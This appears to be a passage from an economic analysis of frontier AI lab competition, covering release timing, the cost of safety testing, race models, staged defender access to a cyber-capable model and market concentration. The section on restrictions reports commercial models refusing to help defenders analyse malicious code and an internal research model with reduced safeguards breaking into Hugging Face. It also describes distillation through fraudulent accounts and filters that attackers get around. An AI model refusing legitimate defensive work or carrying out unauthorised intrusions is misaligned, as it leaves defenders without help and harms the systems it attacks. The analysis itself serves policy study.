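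Real release costs are near the edge of the range without a stable pattern. Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized revenues totaled roughly $118 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 0.4 to 0.8 percent of that is about $470 million to $940 million, similar to the cost of the largest training runs. A new version of an existing base costs much less. A release that also had to cover $2 billion of experiments would fall inside the range.

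The predicted four to six releases a year fit the data reasonably well. By Segreto's count, the average lab released about three and a half flagship models in 2025 and was releasing them at a rate of six and a half a year in early 2026. The game's other prediction, that two equal labs pass the lead back and forth, fits less well. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although the top position changed hands eleven times. Revenue is an imperfect measure of which lab has the most capable model, but Anthropic led too often for this to be two equal labs taking turns.

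The cartel in the table is a single owner of both labs. It releases less often than competing labs because part of the revenue from a new version comes from customers who switch from the other lab, and a joint owner gains nothing when they switch. The planner maximizes the labs' profits plus the benefit to users. It releases more often than competing labs because users keep much of the value of a better model, and the labs earn nothing from that part.

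How much more often the planner releases models than the competing labs do depends on how buyers respond to price, which is hard to estimate. The planner's column uses the low estimate of 0.69. With 1.87, the value that would justify the labs' actual margins, the planner still releases six times a year at a cost of 0.6 percent, compared with the labs' four, and three times at 4 percent, compared with their one and a half.

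But buyers in the game switch at once. At the adjustment speed Zhang and colleagues measured, only about 40 percent of the response to a new version has occurred by its fourth week on sale. A lead of a month or two is therefore worth less to the lab and its users than it is in the game, so the planner's monthly releases are probably too frequent. The planner also ignores any harm from releasing a model with too little testing.

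### When a new model takes months to train

The game's most important simplification is that a frontier model is always ready to release. In the game, a lab that decides in March to release a new model has it that month, but a real lab would have had to start the training run the previous August.

A training lag would matter mainly when a lab does something unexpected. Each lab in the game follows a regular cycle, so its rival could normally predict the next release and start training in time. But if a lab releases three months early, its rival can't answer with a new base model unless it is already training one. Surprises would then benefit a lab more than they do in the game, and labs might no longer follow the regular cycles in the table.

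Anthropic released 8 of the 30 frontier versions that arrived on OpenRouter during the 116 weeks, and the median Anthropic release came a week after a rival's frontier release. A training run takes much longer than that, so Anthropic must have had these models finished or nearly finished when its rivals released theirs.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was responding to its rivals. They released 22 frontier versions in that time, or about one every five weeks. If Anthropic had picked its dates at random, the median gap since the latest rival release would still have been only three to four weeks. The actual gap of one week is noticeably shorter, but with only eight releases, luck may account for some of the difference. Rivals could also have heard of upcoming Claude models and hurried to release first, which would produce the same gap.

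### Finished models in reserve

Some models are usable before their developers announce them. OpenRouter has listed free "stealth" models under its own name, and their real identities became public only later. This lets a developer see how people use a model before committing to a release date. The models worked when they were listed, but the listings are not evidence that their developers considered them finished or were waiting for a rival.

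Releases that fall close together are indirect evidence that labs time them around their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 about three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) described them as "dueling models", and OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* said that OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's. The two companies again released models on the same day on 22 September, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. After the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, US labs responded with rapid product releases, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

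Seven labs released 23 flagships in the first half of 2026. If they had chosen working days at random, one or two pairs from different labs would have fallen on the same day by chance. Two shared days for the same two labs are less likely. If Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model every eight weeks on random working days, the chance of at least two shared days between January and November would be about 1 percent. The chance rises to about 8 percent if shared days between any two of the three leading labs are counted. Coordination of dates therefore better explains at least one of the two days, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

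A lab doesn't need a large reserve to match a rival's release date. If its model is nearly finished, it can skip the last days of post-training or delay the announcement by a week. At the rate frontier versions lose share, delaying a finished model by a week reduces its starting market share by about 5 percent, and delaying it by a month reduces it by about 21 percent. Market growth offsets part of this loss. The loss from a short wait is small enough to accept for a better launch date, but a lab would need a stronger reason to hold a model back for several months.

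Limited computing power can delay a release. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 because demand exceeded what it could serve. A lab that expects the same problem may hold back a finished model until it has more chips or has retired an older version. Outsiders could easily mistake the timing of the eventual release for a response to a rival that released something that week.

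### Why releases bunch together

Zhang and colleagues' game can't explain two labs releasing on the same day, since its labs never release even in the same month. Preemption can produce clusters once there are three firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show how, using the same falling adoption cost as before. A sole adopter again earns 440 a year, and each of three adopters earns 150. The profit with two adopters decides whether the first two move together:

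| Yearly profit of each firm when two have adopted | First adopts after | Second adopts after | Third adopts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11.0 years | 11.0 years | 15.9 years |
| 240 | 10.5 years | 12.4 years | 15.9 years |

When two adopters earn 300 each, second place is so much better than third that firms race for it, which brings the second adoption forward to 11.0 years. To have the market to itself, a firm would have to adopt even earlier, and earning 440 instead of 300 for a short time doesn't justify the higher cost, so the first two firms adopt together. When two adopters earn only 240 each, the second adoption comes later, and a period alone in the market is worth the extra cost of adopting first.

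About three labs are at the frontier in 2026, and sharing the lead is not much worse than holding it alone. In Zhang and colleagues' demand system, a lab that leads alone by 0.3 standard deviations has 46 percent of the market. If two of the three labs share that lead, each has 36 percent. However, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler assume that firms that haven't adopted yet earn the same whatever their rivals do. An AI lab's old model loses revenue each time a rival releases a new one, so their result shows that preemption could cause releases to cluster, but not that it caused the clusters seen among AI labs.

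Labs could also release at the same time because they all waited. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when there is little to gain from going first, both firms can wait and then adopt late, at the same time. This requires both firms to have existing products they would rather not disrupt, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Such waiting is hard to reconcile with 2026, when labs were releasing flagship models every two months.

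Releases can also fall close together for reasons other than racing. A lab can learn from a rival's release that customers want a certain kind of product, or what price they will pay for it. New chips reach several labs in the same months, and research ideas spread between them, so their training runs can start and end at similar times. These shared causes can easily lead two labs to release models in the same month, but would rarely lead them to choose the same day.

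## Holding back a finished model for safety testing

By the time a model is finished, the lab has already spent the money to train it, so that spending is no reason to test for longer or to skip a test. Waiting costs the lab more the faster the model loses value, and frontier models lose value fast.

### What four weeks of testing cost

Suppose a version's revenue share falls by a steady 3.2 log points a year from the day it is ready, even if it isn't on sale, because rivals keep improving. In a market that doesn't grow, a delay of T years leaves exp(−3.2T) of the version's lifetime revenue. A four-week delay leaves 0.78 of that revenue, a loss of about 22 percent. If the market grows by 1.5 log points a year, the version's revenue falls by 1.7 log points a year, and the same delay costs about 12 percent.

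These illustrative figures assume constant rates, no discounting, no improvement to the model during the wait, no reaction from rivals and no fixed end date for the version. If a successor took over all the version's sales 26 weeks after the version was ready, a four-week wait would cost 27 percent in the flat market. The lab's loss is smaller than the version's, because many customers keep paying for the lab's older model in the meantime.

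A lab has to weigh this cost against the harm that testing could prevent. Suppose a version would bring in $10 billion at a 60 percent gross margin, so a four-week delay would cost $1.3 billion in profit in a flat market. Suppose also that a serious flaw would cost the lab $10 billion in damages and lost customers, and that four weeks of testing would certainly find it. Testing is then profitable for the lab only if the chance of a flaw is above 13 percent. If the flaw would do $100 billion of harm in total, testing is worthwhile for society at any chance above 1.3 percent, leaving aside what users lose by waiting. Between 1.3 and 13 percent, the lab makes more money by releasing the model without this testing, even though society would be better off if it tested.

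Labs can reduce the delay by testing saved copies during training. But post-training changes how a model behaves, so some tests have to wait for the final weights.

### Why a flaw found late gets a patch

The same calculation shows why a lab will rarely retrain a finished model from the beginning:

| Remedy | Assumed delay | Revenue lost, flat market | Revenue lost, growing market |
|---|---|---|---|
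| New instructions or an added filter | 3 days | 3% | 1% |
| More post-training | 3 weeks | 17% | 9% |
| New base model | 7 months | 85% | 63% |

A new base model also means paying for a second training run. If the lab had found the flaw two weeks into the original run, it could have restarted having lost only those two weeks, with most of the chip time unspent. The longer a lab waits to test, the more it saves by patching a flaw instead of starting over.

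The 63 to 85 percent figure is somewhat too high, because a lab that starts again can use newer methods and will end up with a better model, which would in effect be its next release. The lab will therefore usually patch the current version and try to remove the cause of the flaw in the next base model.

A patch may only hide the problem. A filter can block requests for attack software, but the ability to write it stays in the weights, and anyone who gets around the filter can use it. A lab can keep patching a model it hosts, but it can't patch copies that other people have downloaded.

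### Cutting corners to win a race

A rival can make holding back a model for testing look even less worthwhile. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

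Suppose all capabilities are public and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore gives up if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

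Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind. Private information is therefore usually safer than public information, but the reverse is true in the last row, where there is less enmity and little return to skill.

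Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, questioned the assumption that the competitor with the highest performance always wins. In their model, two states with performance levels k₁ and k₂ win with probabilities proportional to exp(mk₁) and exp(mk₂). A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and a 99 percent chance if m is 50. Public information is less risky than private information unless m is high, because states that learn they are far apart race less hard.

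Ordinary model releases look more like a race with a low m. A lab that is slightly ahead gets a larger share of the market, but not all of it, and can lose its lead at the next release. The original model fits better if one lab could gain a lasting advantage by reaching some level of AI first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that with enough firms in such a race, each keeps going even when success has a negative expected value.

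*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' unsafe choices to their position in the race, their opponent's behavior and momentum from the first round. These findings came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylized race in which players risked only their own payoffs, so they are weak evidence about labs whose mistakes would harm others.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a decision closer to the one a lab faces with a finished model. Two firms each choose between releasing now and beta testing for a period first, which gives an imperfect signal of safety. A release shows the whole market whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that releases alone gets a larger market share later, for example because it learns from its users' data.

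If testing is perfect and an early release loses money on average, the firms' joint profit is highest when both wait, but each may still release early to avoid losing market share. When tests are good, similar products make such a race more likely, because if one is safe the other probably is too, and the firm that waited will have lost share for nothing. But if testing is poor and both products carry the same risks, each firm would rather let its rival release first and learn from the result, so competition can produce too few early releases.

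### Giving defenders a head start

A lab can also release a model to some users before others. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, which let selected partners use it to find and fix flaws.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to hold back a finished model as a Stackelberg game in which the lab moves first. The lab can choose a window of W weeks, during which defenders have the new model and attackers have to use the previous one. The new model becomes public when the window closes. The lab can also release it to everyone immediately or to nobody.

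Defenders and attackers then compete over each software flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch that the defender has shipped. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its model. Every week of attacks does damage in proportion to the share of users without the patch. Landolt and colleagues solve this contest backwards from its last week, and the lab picks the window that maximizes

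defenders' welfare − c · W,

where c is the lab's weekly cost of delay.

They set the speed of installation from industry data, which put the average time to fix a flaw at about 63 days. The chances of success are much softer numbers. They come from five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, who read benchmark results and the models' documentation:

| Chance of success per week | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
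|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a weekly chance κ of being completed takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to produce an exploit from scratch, while the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker who only has Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview usually ships first. But when both sides had the same model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as that model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and defenders' welfare hardly changed.

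With two flaws to fix, the best period of early access for defenders to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with immediate public release. With one flaw, the best period is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the chances of success within the range over which the simulated experts disagreed. Early access for defenders was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on which pair of successive models they compared.

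Landolt and colleagues assume that the lab's cost of delay, c, is 0.05 per week, on a scale where a week of attacks on completely unpatched users causes a loss of 1. They chose this value from the range in which a limited window is optimal. If c is high enough, the lab releases to everyone at once. The 24-week window raises defenders' welfare by 3.48, and the lab loses 1.2. By the decay calculation above, however, holding a version back for 24 weeks would cost 54 to 77 percent of the version's public lifetime revenue, before counting what the selected partners pay. The lab in the game accepts the delay because it counts all of the defenders' losses as its own, and it would choose no window if it counted none of them.

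Anthropic's restricted release resembles the game's solution. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that early access can speed up repairs, but it doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented or whether 24 weeks is the right length. The game also leaves out competing labs, and a rival that released a similar model would end the head start.

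### When attackers can get a similar model elsewhere

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers must wait for the lab to release its model. They may steal the weights, distill the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. In the paper's welfare model, capable attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S per year, and defenders without early access do so at a rate λ_D. If λ_S is higher than λ_D, withholding the AI model gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives those defenders.

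Early access helps only if the selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders do so at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With Commey's illustrative values for defender speed (μ = 2.5) and attacker speed (λ_S = 0.95), a 24-week window succeeds 58 percent of the time. With slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and faster attackers (λ_S = 4), even a year-long window succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

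Nobody has measured these rates. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week window is five and a half months, so it could end around when substitutes appear. Attackers may need longer to put a new model to use, or less time if they steal one.

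Fast substitution alone doesn't justify publishing the weights. Casual attackers would gain the most from publication, because they have few other ways to get the capability. Commey compared four options: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by open weights, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Under his baseline assumptions, early access for defenders narrowly beat open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent and controlled access in 18 percent. Controlled access rose to 32 percent when he widened the ranges of the assumptions, so these shares mostly reflect which assumptions he allowed.

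Restrictions can also hinder defenders. After an autonomous agent broke into its systems in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but they refused to process the malicious code. It instead used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Because that model had not been released, delaying a release would not have prevented the attack.

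### Warnings that competitors can read

A lab that announces a danger also tells rivals something about its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn defenders. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may speed up its own research in response to a warning. In the model, advanced labs have more to lose from this and stay silent more often.

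In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. A larger reward for reporting produces more warnings but also more racing, and above a certain level it raises the total risk of an accident. A confidential channel to defenders works much better in the example. More than 30 percent of each group then reports, and the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings.

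Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce accident risk if the lab's only gain from them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab warns only when the added protection outweighs the added racing. This result can fail when publicity gives the lab another reason to warn. OpenAI's chief executive called the Mythos Preview announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding finds no public evidence that the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

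### Reasons to test anyway

A lab that is liable for all the harm its product causes may wait too long to release it, because the lab keeps only part of the product's benefit. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist releases at the right time if its share of the total harm equals its share of the total benefit. If users gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the lab keeps a quarter of the benefit and should bear a quarter of the harm. Under competition, the correct level of liability aligns only the firms' joint interest with society's, so each firm may still rush its release to beat its rival.

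Commey points out that controlled access also protects a lab's subscription revenue and usage data, so a lab may restrict a model more than is good for society. A restricted release is therefore weak evidence that a lab is giving up profit for safety.

Reputation gives labs a reason to test because it affects sales of every later model, while testing delays only one. A four-week delay costs $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion for a version with $10 billion of lifetime revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of about $67 billion a year, an incident that drove away 3 percent of customer spending for one year would cost about $2 billion. Reputation is a weaker safeguard against harms that customers can't trace to a model, or that fall on people who aren't customers.

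Large companies also add some pressure, because they check a model before building it into their systems. A lab that gives them early access can run its own tests at the same time, so it loses fewer sales to them from the delay. The companies mainly check whether the model works for them, so a model that helps someone else attack a power grid can still pass.

Regulation can impose the same test on every lab. Choi and colleagues see a case for direct rules such as the EU's AI Act, because liability can't remove the advantage of going first. Each lab would also lose much less market share if all of them delayed together. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a lab with 27 percent of the market that paused for four weeks while its rivals carried on would lose about 15 percent of its share. If all the labs paused together, each would lose about 4 percent of its share to open-weight models and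 other outside options.

### Slowing down together

Proposals for a joint slowdown predate the current models. In March 2023, an open letter with more than 33,000 signatures called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the frontier*, issued by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor joined, and that Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one.

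Anthropic takes a similar position in its stock-market filing. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts outside evaluators working inside it but treats the rest of the *Pacing the frontier* agenda as something the whole industry has to do. He also reads the filing as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI development.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would stop advancing their technology without a contract. A firm that stops can't restart, and each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent if its rival stood still. While the monthly risk of disaster is below 2 percent, a firm may continue even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk is higher, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the time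 the risk passes 2 percent, because each knows the other will follow.

Both labs may keep racing until disaster strikes if news of a stop arrives slowly or if each doubts that its rival would ever stop. Knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safe for a lab to stop too, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability can make a close race more dangerous. A slowdown agreement would therefore need inspectors who can confirm that training has stopped, and it might work better if they did not disclose how capable each lab's models are.

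Better monitoring has a drawback when firms only partly trust each other. If a firm will learn quickly that its rival has stopped, it can keep going until the rival does. Each may therefore wait for the other to stop first, and Fudenberg and Koh find that only even faster detection gets them to stop early again. In their model, the risk comes from developing the technology, not from selling it. Labs that agreed only to delay their releases, while they kept training and using the next models internally, would leave that risk unchanged.

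## How many labs can stay at the frontier

Labs can agree to slow down more easily if there are few of them. How many can stay at the frontier depends on how much it costs to keep up with the best models and how cheaply others can copy them. Rising spending tends to keep the number small even when the market grows, but copying lets other developers rejoin the competition, usually with models some months behind the best.

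### Why a larger market may not hold more labs

If every firm in an industry has to pay the same entry fee, such as the price of a licence or of the smallest workable factory, a larger market has room for more firms. Economists call such a fee an exogenous sunk cost, because technology or law sets it. An endogenous sunk cost is spending that firms choose to attract customers, such as research or advertising. If buyers reward quality, a larger market makes each improvement worth more, so firms spend more on improvements. John Sutton developed this distinction in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

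Ford and Stern (2011) work through a numerical example of Sutton's model in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. Buyers spend a total of S and choose the product with the best ratio of quality to price. If N identical firms compete, each earns S/N² before its sunk cost. The sunk cost is 101 for a product of the lowest quality, u = 1, and 101 + 150(u² − 1) for a better one.

If quality is fixed at 1, firms enter until S/N² has fallen to 101, so N is √(S/101). If firms can choose their quality, each raises it until a further improvement costs as much as it earns, which happens when

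2S(N − 1)²/N³ = 300u².

Firms again enter until no profit is left. Solving both conditions together gives the following numbers:

| Market size S | Firms with a fixed entry fee | Firms competing on quality | Sunk cost per firm when they compete on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 101 |
| 4,000 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 540 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1,415 |
| 100,000 | 31.5 | 2.6 | 14,500 |

If the result is 2.7, two firms make a profit and a third would lose money. When the market grows a hundredfold, each firm's sunk cost grows more than a hundredfold, and the extra revenue pays for better products instead of supporting more firms.

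Buyers can still gain when firms compete on quality. In a market of 10,000, ten firms with a fixed fee would sell a product of quality 1 at a price of 1.11. Firms that compete on quality charge 1.60 for a product of quality 3.1, which gives buyers about twice as much quality for their money.

The market can hold more firms if the cost of quality rises more steeply. If that cost rose with the fourth power of quality instead of the square, a very large market would hold between three and four firms. With the tenth power, it would hold nearly seven.

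Evidence from other industries mostly supports Sutton's theory, which he tested on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found that industries with exogenous sunk costs can be less concentrated than those with endogenous sunk costs, and that their minimum concentration falls faster as the market grows. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) compared supermarkets, which invest in large stores and a wide selection, with grocery stores, which compete mostly on location. The four biggest supermarket firms kept more than 30 percent of the market however large the city, while the minimum share for the four biggest grocery firms fell below 10 percent.

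### The argument for concentration in AI

Training spending looks like an endogenous sunk cost, because labs choose how much to spend and buyers respond strongly to the capability that spending produces. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that as the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. It adds that the market is also growing, and that it is unclear whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

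On recent figures, the market has mostly grown faster than training costs. The cost of the largest training runs is estimated to grow twofold to 3.5-fold a year, while revenue has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. If training costs did not depend on the size of the market, there would now be room for more labs. In Sutton's model, however, labs spend more because the market grows. Anthropic's accounts fit this model better, because despite its rapid growth, its operating costs still slightly exceeded its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

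Korinek and Vipra's forecasts show how quickly the market can change. The first version of their work, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve most cheaply. In a draft for an April 2024 meeting, Vipra and Korinek (2024) put OpenAI and Google far ahead of other labs, with OpenAI's models accounting for 69 percent of spending on generative AI in 2023. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. GPT-4 was then twenty months old, so most of the sixteen had caught up with an earlier frontier, not the current one. But the top four labs were close together. In blind comparisons, users would have preferred the first-ranked model to the fourth only 58 percent of the time.

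The case for concentration also rests on low serving costs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that a query costs little compared with development, so a lab's average cost per user falls as it gains users. More users do spread out the cost of research, but serving them was not cheap in 2025 and 2026. By the gross margin estimates above, it took more than half of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A large lab therefore has less of a cost advantage over smaller rivals than a large software company does, because extra copies of software cost almost nothing.

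Social networks often end up with one dominant firm because each user benefits when others join. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is much weaker for AI models. Labs can learn from their users' conversations, but those conversations are not the main reason models improve. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that such learning can favor the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data helps less than the last.

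They expect user inertia to make it far harder for a rival to win customers. That doesn't fit developers who use OpenRouter, who switch models within weeks. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Inertia is more plausible for people with years of chat history, or for companies that have connected a coding agent to their internal systems.

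Korinek and Vipra's most distinctive argument is that AI may speed up AI research. A lab with the best internal model would then develop the next one faster, and its lead could keep growing. In October 2024, Google reported that AI was writing more than a quarter of its new code. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' data up to October 2026, the average lead a developer gained from a major release shrank by about 60 percent within a year. This is evidence against a continually growing lead so far, but the estimate has wide error bars. The data also cover only released models, so they would miss a lead based on a model that a lab had not released.

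New labs also need scarce chips and researchers. xAI still reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra take as proof that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. Inflection, a start-up that had been training its own large models, gave up in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence. xAI's later history shows that staying at the frontier is harder than reaching it. By 2026 its parent company was renting out large amounts of computing power to competitors, and Matsuoka describes both xAI and Meta as "former AI labs". That goes too far for xAI, which still sold a competitive model, Grok 4.5, in July 2026.

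Established labs could also try to keep rivals out by their choice of model or by buying excess capacity, but neither strategy looked effective in 2026. The main barrier is having to match rivals' research spending for every generation of models.

### What it costs to catch up

A lab that follows the leaders can avoid much of the cost of developing a model because it doesn't have to find out what works. Final training runs use only a small part of research computing, and most of the rest goes to experiments. Once one lab has found a good method, others can use it without repeating the failed experiments.

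A follower saves more by learning the results of a leader's experiments when those experiments took up more of the leader's budget. Suppose a leader spends $4.5 billion on experiments and $0.5 billion on the final run of a model. A follower starts a year later, when better algorithms and chips have cut the cost of the same result to about a quarter. If it has to repeat only a tenth of the experiments, it pays about $110 million for them and $125 million for the final run, or about 5 percent of what the leader spent. If the leader had instead spent $0.5 billion on experiments and $4.5 billion on the final run, the follower would pay about 23 percent.

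In practice, followers have to work out some of the leaders' results for themselves. Labs shared their methods much less after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Z.ai and MiniMax, two of the Chinese developers that trail the leaders, used most of their research computing for work other than final training runs, so they were not simply copying known methods. But each spent less than a twentieth as much on research computing as OpenAI.

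Matsuoka expects the gap between the cost of training a frontier model and the cost of catching up to widen. He puts a frontier run at $1.5 billion in 2026, which is higher than most estimates, and projects $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. Over the same period, he expects the cost of reproducing the previous frontier to fall from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. Both projections are scenarios, and their accuracy is unknown. The $5 million figure assumes that followers can start from a free base model that somebody else paid to train. If developers stopped publishing their weights, catching up would cost much more.

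DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of cheap imitation. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its base model at $5.6 million, and a later account put the cost of the reinforcement learning at $294,000. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts these figures with Dario Amodei's 2024 projection that frontier runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. It argues that extra spending on training was bringing less and less advantage.

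That comparison exaggerates the saving. Amodei was projecting the cost of future frontier models, while R1 matched a model that was already on sale. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, and Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on the company's efficiency claims. Still, a follower can take some customers from the leader's current model without matching its next one.

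### The narrowing gap

Zhang and colleagues measured the capability gap between the best model on OpenRouter and the best open-weight one. From early 2024 to spring 2026, the gap shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. At the frontier's average rate of progress, open-weight models went from about nine months behind to four and a half. The UK's AI Security Institute found a delay close to the more recent figure on cyber tasks.

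Based on Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how buyers respond to capability, the frontier model would once have won eight times the share of an equally priced open-weight rival. By spring 2026, it would have won about three times the rival's share, an advantage that can still support a much higher price.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier in July 2026. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and second on a test of long office projects. Moonshot priced it like a frontier model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Running the index cost 29 percent less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced text at less than half the speed.

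K3's release may have hurt other followers more than the leaders. Taboga found that around the announcement, shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35 percent and shares in MiniMax fell 17 percent. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic fell only 2 percent, and those tied to OpenAI fell 5 percent. These numbers do not isolate K3's effect, because other news also moved prices that week and the futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges with few buyers and sellers. But they are consistent with the idea that a new open-weight model mainly replaces other open-weight models.

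Taboga attributes the leaders' resilience to things that published weights do not include. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT also get tools, search, enough chips to answer quickly, and a company they can hold to a contract. K3's weights are free, but Moonshot soon ran short of chips to serve the model's users, so its rivals do not have to compete with a free service.

### How much does distillation explain?

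Followers can learn from a leader's model outputs as well as its methods. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, which concentrated on coding, tool use and long tasks, the areas where Moonshot's Kimi K3 model later had its best reported results. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such data, and the accusations remain contested.

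If the allegation is correct, the data were cheap. At an average of 5,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost $1.2 million, far less than any lab would need to build the model that produced them.

But a follower can't copy everything this way. Taboga points out that a model trained on another model's answers sees only the situations that its teacher got into. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example of how to recover. Suppose it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently of earlier steps. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is

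1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

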